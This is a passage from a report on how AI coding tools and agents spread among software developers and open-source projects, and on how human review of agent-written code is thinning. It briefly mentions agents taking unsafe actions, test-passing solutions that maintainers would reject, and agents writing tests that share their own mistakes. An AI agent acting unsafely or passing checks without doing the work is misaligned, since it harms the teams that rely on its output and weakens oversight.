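| Easing of legal fears | After new contracts or court rulings | Companies and projects that had worried most about the law |

### Measurements and experience

Measured productivity may have persuaded some large companies that had their own data, but companies generally issued mandates without waiting for favourable results. Some targets also went far beyond the evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2025 the chief technology officer of a business software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year through AI. The trials of Copilot at Microsoft and two other companies had found a gain of about a quarter.

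Programmers didn't need to read a trial to notice that a tool had saved them a tedious afternoon. The researcher Daniel Russo found that early adoption depended strongly on whether a tool fitted the way developers already worked. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) summarizes his result as showing that developers often abandon tools that don't fit, however capable the tools are. Developers' impressions of a tool can be wrong, as METR's first trial showed, but they still affect what developers do.

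Murphy-Hill and colleagues used Microsoft's records to examine both which engineers tried Copilot CLI and which kept using it. They counted an engineer as staying if she used it on at least 5 of the 14 days from her first use. An engineer whose manager used the tool was much more likely to try it, but her odds of staying were only 22% higher. Engineers who had been opening at least two pull requests a week had 31% higher odds of staying than those who had opened none. People who already used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try the CLI but less likely to stay, perhaps because the editor version was good enough.

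These figures suggest that once people have tried a tool, its usefulness matters more and their manager's example matters less. But colleagues still mattered. An engineer's odds of continuing to use the tool were 66% higher when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager used it than when nobody did. Colleagues may make a tool more useful by showing one another what it can do, so it is hard to separate imitation from usefulness.

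### What an order can achieve

The software company's "2×" target is good evidence that an order can get developers to start using AI tools. It led to a wave of adoption, and after February 2026 only 36 developers in the sample were still working without the AI tools the company tracked. Other employers might see a weaker response, because this company already favoured AI and paid for unlimited use.

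The order had much less immediate effect on output. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and found that pull requests barely increased when the target was announced. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. Heavy users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, though some heavy users may have used AI more because they were already productive. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The order apparently got developers to use AI, but they still needed time to become good at it.

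Even developers with the same manager can differ widely in how much they use AI tools. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 pairs of developers at a large software company for *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*. Both members of a pair had the same manager, job level and main programming language, but one used Copilot much more. Over eight weeks, the frequent users used it on a median of 33 days and the others on a median of 5.5.

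Frequent users tended to treat Copilot as a colleague, try it on many kinds of work and adjust their requests when it failed. Infrequent users more often saw it as a better search or autocomplete feature, and gave up sooner. One infrequent user had an agent change about 15 files, got errors and returned to "the slow and methodic way". The researchers show that sharing a manager, a codebase and a free tool does not make people use it equally, but they can't show how much managers matter in general because they deliberately chose pairs with different habits.

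Some developers told Miller and colleagues that pressure kept them from learning. Managers expected faster work now that developers had AI, so developers had less time to experiment and fell back on methods they knew. The researchers call this the "Productivity Pressure Paradox". If it is common, a mandate could raise the number of users while delaying when many of them find the tool useful.

### Imitation spreads bans too

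*What Should I Do?* (2026) notes that peer influence has spread other programming tools. At Microsoft, colleagues' use of Copilot CLI was the best predictor of who would try it. An engineer's odds of trying the tool were 54% higher if at least a quarter of her regular code review partners used it, but 216% higher if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager did. She presumably knew many of the people in that second group less well, so simple imitation doesn't quite explain the difference, but encouragement from the senior manager could.

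Open-source maintainers also looked at one another's rules. Yang and colleagues found 30 of their 67 projects by following references from other projects. But copying doesn't explain why most policies permit AI, because maintainers can copy a ban just as easily. In February 2026, a participant in Debian's mailing-list debate cited Gentoo's ban as a precedent.

### Volunteers who had no manager

Of the open-source project policies that Hora and colleagues collected, 83.3% allow AI-assisted code. This is some evidence that employer mandates were not the main cause of the shift in norms, since volunteers are not subject to them. The evidence is limited because companies run many popular open-source projects and pay many of the contributors to others, and the researchers did not report results for volunteer projects separately.

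Debian is a better test because no company owns it and its developers settle major questions by vote. They discussed AI in early 2026 without voting, then returned to it in July and voted from 15 to 28 August, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). They chose "Responsible Use of Generative AI" from nine options, which ranged from a full ban to permission with conditions, as reported in Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable*. According to It's FOSS, contributors must understand, review and test AI output, which has to meet the same standards as any other work. The resolution justifies allowing the tools on the grounds that they can make contributors more productive.

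Debian has kept individual votes secret since 2022, so developers could vote for a ban without their employers or colleagues finding out. The result is therefore much better evidence of what developers approve of than usage figures from a company that requires its developers to use AI tools.

Debian was under a different kind of pressure, because it distributes software that other projects write. Thorsten Glaser had proposed that anything made with a generative model could be no freer than the model, which would have kept much AI-assisted software out of Debian's main collection. Someone replying on the mailing list pointed out that this would exclude the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and LLVM. That was a strong argument against Glaser's rule, but not against banning AI in Debian's own work. Gentoo has such a ban and still distributes programs whose developers used AI, but Debian's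 developers chose not to adopt one.

The vote doesn't rule out indirect pressure from employers. Many Debian developers have jobs in software, where they may have learned to use AI under a mandate. Others may have voted for permission only because nobody could enforce a ban. Well-known mandates also came before most written open-source policies, as one would expect if employees changed first. But the policy dates don't show when practice changed, because contributors to many projects were already using agents by the time maintainers wrote the policies.

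Volunteers and employers also ended up with different norms. The most favourable position Hora and colleagues recorded was encouragement, which appeared in only 20 of the 281 policies. Employers went further and required AI use. Management pressure is therefore a good explanation for the expectation that employees use AI, but a weaker one for the belief that using it is acceptable.

### Legal fears eased unevenly

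At large companies, the timing fits the legal explanation well. Several restricted AI tools in early 2023, suppliers offered better data terms and indemnities later that year, and wider use followed. But the new terms only removed an obstacle, and not everywhere. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) reports that developers at larger German companies said strict data rules still barred them from public models and required them to use internal tools.

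Open-source projects had no such contracts and no court ruling to reassure them. Debian's developers accepted AI without waiting for legal certainty. Their resolution, quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, expressly leaves the copyright questions open and relies on contributors' judgement.

Legal fears may still help explain which projects banned AI. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) examined policies from 209 projects and recorded the reasons given. Copyright or licensing appeared in 57% of the 42 bans but 26% of the 34 policies that allowed AI under special rules. Maintainers' workload appeared in 81% of the bans and 88% of the special-rule policies, so it does not distinguish the two groups. The researchers chose a varied rather than representative sample, and a project's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The more permissive policies gave no reasons, perhaps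 because their maintainers saw nothing to justify.

### Complying while disapproving

An employee under a mandate may use AI every day and keep her objections to herself. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. It can sustain itself because each person sees the others comply and concludes that they approve. Kuran used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. If employees use AI because they wrongly believe their colleagues approve of it, that use could fall quickly once they learn what their colleagues think.

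*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) examines the reasons for this kind of compliance at a Danish software company. The company had begun promoting AI a year earlier and now graded staff on a five-level scale of "AI maturity". One of the 21 people interviewed, a test manager, called the measuring "offensive and uncomfortable" and was sure that her colleagues were also "motivated to use AI by fear". A software architect said he had become "just a prompt monkey". When the researchers showed participants their findings, one said that staff had discussed some of them "in the corridors and during lunches" but never openly.

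These employees kept quiet mostly about the downsides of the change, such as having to answer for code they did not fully understand or losing the part of the job they enjoyed. Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI itself. Low use did not always mean disapproval, either. One participant had heard colleagues say, "I don't know what I'm allowed to do, so I don't do anything." Interviews at one company can't show how common any of this is, and people who feared for their jobs may have been guarded even with researchers.

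Anonymous surveys give a rough idea of the gap between use and approval. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 83% of respondents used AI at work and 62% viewed it favourably. If similar people answered both questions, at least a fifth used AI without viewing it favourably. Some of them were neutral, and some may have chosen to use it despite their doubts, so this figure doesn't measure how many people used AI against their will.

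Relaxing the pressure is a better test of its effect. When the Chinese medical-device company halved its quota, genuine use hardly changed, so the pressure had mostly been producing pointless use. But the company still had a quota, and the staff were not programmers.

### What drove use and what shaped the conditions

Developers' sense that the tools were useful is the best-supported cause of lasting, voluntary use. It explains why some of METR's participants refused paid work without AI, although nobody had ordered them to use it. Among employees, management pressure may have been just as important in getting people to start, but the evidence doesn't show which mattered more because the tools were improving while the mandates spread. Imitation probably strengthened both, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of doing similar work and having the same managers. Better legal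 terms made wider use possible at cautious companies, and published productivity measurements seem to have mattered least.

The conditions on use have different causes. All 34 conditional policies that Robles and German examined cited code quality and the need for contributors to understand their work, and nearly all cited the burden on maintainers. These concerns are older than AI. Professional standards probably had their main influence here, through the long-standing expectation that authors can explain their code rather than through formal codes of ethics.

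Incidents mostly made such conditions stricter. At Node.js, a member of the technical steering committee submitted a 19,000-line pull request generated with Claude Code, and more than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts Node.js, still allowed AI in its March 2026 policy. Failures at curl and Amazon also led to new limits or more review rather than a ban.

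Open-source maintainers with too much to review usually responded by asking more of contributors, but the company with the "2×" target let software do more of the reviewing. Each reviewer there had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo merged changes more often than before, but that measure would miss faults nobody had found yet.

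## What the record predicts for more autonomous agents

At the company that told its engineers to double their output, about a third of pull requests got no human review. As agents need less supervision, other teams will also have to choose between reading everything and merging less, or merging more and leaving some of it unread. Most of the written rules assume a person reads everything.

### What the person still does

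An agent's autonomy is easiest to describe by what the person using it still does:

| Degree of autonomy | What the person does | What she may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve each step | Allows or refuses every command and edit | Problems that show only in the finished change |
| Review the result | Leaves the agent alone, then reads the whole change before merging it | Side effects of commands the agent ran along the way |
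| Sample results | Reads some changes and leaves the rest to tests and other programs | Most individual faults |
| Handle failures | Steps in when a test fails, an alarm goes off or a customer complains | Anything that has not yet caused visible trouble |

The same programmer may approve every step an agent takes on a payment system but only glance at a finished prototype. More approval isn't always safer, because someone who has to allow 200 commands in an hour will probably stop reading them. That person might do better to let the agent finish and then study the result.

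An agent's autonomy is separate from its access, so an agent that works all night on a copy of a project can do less harm than one that asks permission for each command on a live database. Many open-source maintainers also care who starts the work. They accept a patch that an agent wrote at a person's request but refuse agents that choose their own tasks. Hora and colleagues report, for example, that the Starship project prohibits agents "operating in an automated loop".

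A few projects have begun to record how autonomously AI tools worked. The maintainers of shap, a Python library for explaining machine learning models' predictions, instruct Claude to note whether it worked alone, followed a person's direction or only gave advice.

### How much supervision was normal in 2026

Most programmers who used agents in 2026 still supervised them closely. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. About 69% used a single agent at a time. Daily use was more common among those with multiple specialized agents (85%) than among those with one (54%).

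The 63% doesn't show how many people read the finished code. Under the strictest open-source policies, a programmer may let an agent work alone for an hour and then check every line, but may not approve each step without reading it.

Programmers were more cautious with live systems. In Stack Overflow's 2026 annual survey, 67% used AI to generate code in areas they knew well and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. The share who let an agent act on those systems is probably lower still, because pasting an error message into a chat tool also counts as troubleshooting.

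Of the 281 open-source policies that Hora and colleagues classified, 26 refuse fully autonomous agents and only three accept a low level of human involvement. Opposition extends beyond those 26 policies, because a project that bans AI-written code has no need to mention agents, and the 189 policies that require a high level of human involvement in effect rule out unsupervised agents. One of the three policies that accept low involvement belongs to Plate, a text editor framework whose maintainers welcome "vibe-coded" pull requests and tell agents to reply to review bots' comments.

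Hora and colleagues expect these rules to loosen as the tools improve, with guidelines for agents replacing prohibitions. There is little evidence either way so far. NetBox has moved in that direction, but another project revised its policy to forbid agents from interacting with its repository.

Programmers have handed over more of the work without giving up responsibility for it. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) first studied how four well-known early adopters divided their work with agents in 2025, then asked 242 people about the same tasks in August and September 2026. Agent users now wanted to share two kinds of work that the early adopters had kept for themselves, one involving planning and the other the information an agent works from. But users and non-users agreed almost unanimously that developers should answer for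 an agent's mistakes. The researchers asked about accountability after the questions on dividing tasks so that it would not influence those answers. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn and their own contacts, and most worked in Germany, so the exact percentages mean little, but the sample alone is unlikely to explain near-unanimous agreement.

### The companies that delegate most

AI companies give agents longer and harder jobs than most employers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

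The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so the figure for all their work is probably lower. It also does not measure how many results were merged. Someone had to identify the unusable 54%, which can take as long as doing a small task by hand. Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, but if the odds of success grew at the same rate for another seven months, about 71% of these tasks would succeed in May 2027, and a researcher who stopped checking would still accept nearly three failures in every ten results.

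Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents were already producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. At that rate, reading the output would take a researcher's whole day even if she could read it three times as fast as she could have produced it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes in October 2026 still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, and found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). These figures cover different groups of programmers, but both could be true of the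 same group, because a person can direct every change while typing almost none of the code. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how autonomously it works.

About 12% of DeepMind's changes needed no human steering or contribution. An engineer may still have approved them, so the figure doesn't measure how many changes were merged without review. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief, called the use of AI to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress. If he is right, the share of changes that need human steering or contribution, about 88% in this record, may soon fall.

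Outside the AI companies, some programmers are giving agents jobs too large to supervise step by step. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who set at least one task that would take an expert more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI, which sells Codex, produced these estimates and used software to estimate how long each task would take a person.

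### Merging code that nobody has read

Even teams whose agents write all the code usually say they review it. At a conference in November 2026, Brian Yang of OpenAI said that agents had written all the code for the advertising product in ChatGPT. The team relied on several layers of tests and on sandboxes, which keep an agent from damaging anything outside them. People reviewed the pull requests in batches, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). Yang acknowledged that the agents had produced slop and taken unsafe actions, and he advised other teams to adopt the method gradually.

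Reviewing code changes in batches can save time, because a reviewer who understands one change can more easily follow the next one in the same part of the program. It can also turn into skimming, and outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing how long the team spent on each batch.

The clearest count of unreviewed code still comes from the company with the "2×" target. If its developers used to merge 100 pull requests in a given period, people reviewed 89 of them at the old rate of 89% and missed 11. After output doubled to 200, people reviewed 68%, or 136, and missed 64. People therefore reviewed about 50% more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose almost sixfold.

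Some individual developers openly read only part of what their agents write. Peter Steinberger, one of the four early adopters in the study by Ververs and colleagues, runs many agents in parallel. He keeps control of a program's overall design and checks the code selectively. He works largely alone, so he has no reviewer. The growing number of people in Stack Overflow's survey who work in an organization of one can likewise skip this reading without breaking a colleague's rule.

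### A team that runs out of reading time

Code review already limits how much teams gain from agents. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 300 million work events at 718 companies and compared those that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but output of finished software rose less because reviews took longer, included more comments and more often led to revisions. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report on what appears to be the same study, puts the increase in review times at 49%.

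A small example shows how soon this becomes a problem. Take a team of five programmers who each submit two changes a day, and suppose a review takes 30 minutes. Then agents let them submit eight changes each:

| | Before agents | With agents | With agents and slower reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes per day | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Minutes per review | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Hours of review per programmer per day | 1 | 4 | 6 |

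The last column applies the 49% increase, though some of that may be time the changes spent waiting rather than being read. It also leaves out the author's reading time. Most policies expect authors to understand the agent's code before they submit it, and if this takes another 45 minutes per change, each programmer needs 12 hours a day for reading alone.

Most teams have reported less than a fourfold increase in output, but a much smaller increase would fill the time these programmers have for review. If each can spare two hours a day, they have 600 minutes in total, enough to review 13 changes at 45 minutes each, or about a third more than before. Ververs and colleagues cite an August 2026 McKinsey study in which a quarter of organizations reported at least doubling their productivity, so some teams have already exceeded that increase. In the same study, 30% reported that productivity fell.

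The team could respond by merging only 13 changes a day, and many companies seem to have done something like this. If they had merged unread code whenever reviewers fell behind, Chen and Stratton would not have found that review limited the companies' output. But an employer that pays for agents will not want to leave most of the agents' work in a queue indefinitely, and programmers have proposed several ways to clear the queue.

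#### Automated review

A second AI model can comment on a change before a person sees it. If those comments halved the reading time, the team could review about 26 of the 40 daily changes instead of 13. To get through all 40, the reviewers would have to finish each one in 15 minutes.

The model that reviews code may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. If the request was ambiguous, both can misread it in the same way, and the reviewing model can then approve the result. Using several different models, as kernel developers do when they filter patches, reduces this risk, but it doesn't help when the necessary information was never written down.

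#### Tests

Programmers can easily run tests on every change, and can often read a test faster than the code it checks. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. When METR asked maintainers about agents' solutions that had passed the automated tests, they said they would have rejected roughly half. If the agent also writes the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the tests, and the tests will pass.

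#### Formal proof

With a formal proof, a computer checks that a program meets its specification for every possible input, not just the ones in the tests. People still have to read the specification, but they don't have to read the code or the proof. The mathematical project in which AI wrote all 2,778 commits depended on this kind of checking. To trust the result, a reader has to check the definitions and the statement of the theorem, but not every step of the proof.

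Specifications are hard to get right. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this. She also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input. She can write both conditions for a sorting function in a minute, but nobody has a complete specification of what a shopping site should do. Small, well-defined components, such as those for encryption, are therefore likely to be the first where proof replaces reading the code.

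#### Review by risk

The team could read all the dangerous changes and sample the rest. Suppose 10 of its 40 daily changes affect payments or passwords. Reading those takes 450 minutes, and reading one in ten of the other 30 takes 135, for a total of 585 of the 600 minutes available.

Sampling is much better at estimating how often agents make mistakes than at catching them. If 2% of the ordinary changes contain a serious fault, the team merges about 12 faulty ones in a month of 20 working days. It reads 60 of the 600 ordinary changes in that time, so it should expect to find about one of the 12. There is a 30% chance (0.98^60) that it finds none, and it might then conclude that the agents are doing fine. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team would have to sample about 150 changes, which would take ten weeks.

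Somebody also has to decide which changes are risky. Even a one-word edit to a settings file can stop a whole site, and if an agent sorts the changes, people won't see the risky ones it mistakes for safe. Fixed rules avoid this by sorting changes according to which part of the system they touch. Amazon, for example, required two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems.

Of the four replies, this one has the most support in practice. All four early adopters in the study by Ververs and colleagues read code more closely when the risk was higher, and they did so before agents became reliable enough for most programmers.

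### Answering for unread code

Under the usual rule, a person must understand every change and take responsibility for it. Someone who reviews only a sample of the changes no longer meets the first requirement but can still take responsibility for all of them. The early adopters already define responsibility in ways that depend less on reading the code. For the programmer Simon Willison, it means delivering code that he has proven to work. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, stresses a final human judgement before release.

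Critics can fairly object that it means little to hold someone responsible for work she can't check. Employees at the Danish software company disliked answering for code they did not fully understand. The objection is strongest where an employer sets a target for output, leaves no time to read the code and then blames the programmer whose name is on the change. It is weaker where the programmer chose the tests, limited the agent's access and could have refused to merge. Heads of large engineering departments have always answered for code they never read, but they could ask the person who wrote it.

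The rule that someone must understand every change will probably last longer in open-source projects than in companies, because open-source maintainers have better reasons to insist on it. They may need to ask the author about a change years later, and they can reject extra patches because they did not pay for them. A company has often paid for the extra patches and wants to use them.

### Four predictions for the end of 2027

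The record supports some predictions that readers can check. The probabilities are judgements, not calculations.

#### Open-source projects will still hold a person responsible

If researchers repeat the count of AI policies in popular projects, more than half of the policies will make a human explicitly accountable, up from 43.4%, and fewer than one in twenty will waive accountability (65% likely). None of the 281 policies waived it in 2026, and five of the 31 revisions with a clear explanation strengthened accountability. OpenInfra has also shown how projects could accept autonomous agents while keeping humans accountable, by requiring a known person or team to take responsibility for the process.

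The prediction could fail if maintainers decide the point is too obvious to write down. Maintainers also copy one another, so a popular template that omits the point could lower the count. Hora and colleagues have published their data and definitions, so others could measure the change.

#### Most agent users will let agents run alone

The share of people who rarely or never let agents run unattended will fall from 63% to below 50% in a Stack Overflow poll (75% likely). Between the 2025 survey and the April 2026 poll, the share who strongly agreed that agents' accuracy was a concern fell from 57% to 47%, and the share for security from 56% to 44%. In the study by Ververs and colleagues, 68% of agent users said they became willing to let AI tools do more work as they gained experience. People also gain little from an agent that takes hours to do a task if they have to watch it the whole time.

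A serious incident could reverse this, especially if employers responded by restricting what agents may do. New users could also hide the trend, since they are likely to watch agents closely. Checking the trend would require Stack Overflow to ask the same question again, and it may not, since it has often reworded its other questions about AI.

#### Live systems will stay more restricted than code

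In Stack Overflow's 2027 survey, the share of respondents who use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems will still be less than half the share who use it to write code in familiar areas (70% likely). In 2026 the shares were 20% and 67%. Replit and Amazon both tightened access to live systems after their best-known failures. Programmers can't always undo a deleted database or an outage as easily as they can discard a bad patch.

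The best reason to doubt this prediction is that agents may be good at such work. OpenAI's agents did much better at watching training runs than at writing complex code, and watching a running system for trouble is a similar job. Employers may also prefer to have an agent respond to overnight alarms, since an engineer would have to wake up first. Comparing the two shares instead of following only one makes the result less sensitive to changes in who answers the survey.

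#### A large company will leave most changes unread

There is a 55% chance that a study or company report will show that people reviewed fewer than half of the merged changes at a company with at least 500 developers. The company with the "2×" target had 802 developers in its sample, and its share of human-reviewed changes fell by 21 percentage points. Another fall of that size would bring it below half. Its developers also undid changes no more often than before, which may encourage other managers to accept less human review.

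Companies might accept unread changes and keep quiet about it, since customers could object and a court might treat an unread change as negligent. Some customers and auditors require a second person to approve every change. Companies could satisfy them with approvals that involve no reading, and the published figures would then overstate how much code people read. Governments could also intervene. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for mandatory safety rules for AI companies, although Pachocki was concerned with AI research, not ordinary software.

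The figure to watch is the share of merged changes on which a person commented or requested revisions, because an approval alone is weak evidence of careful review. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI companies track whether their oversight keeps pace with automated research, and ordinary software companies could report the same for automated coding.
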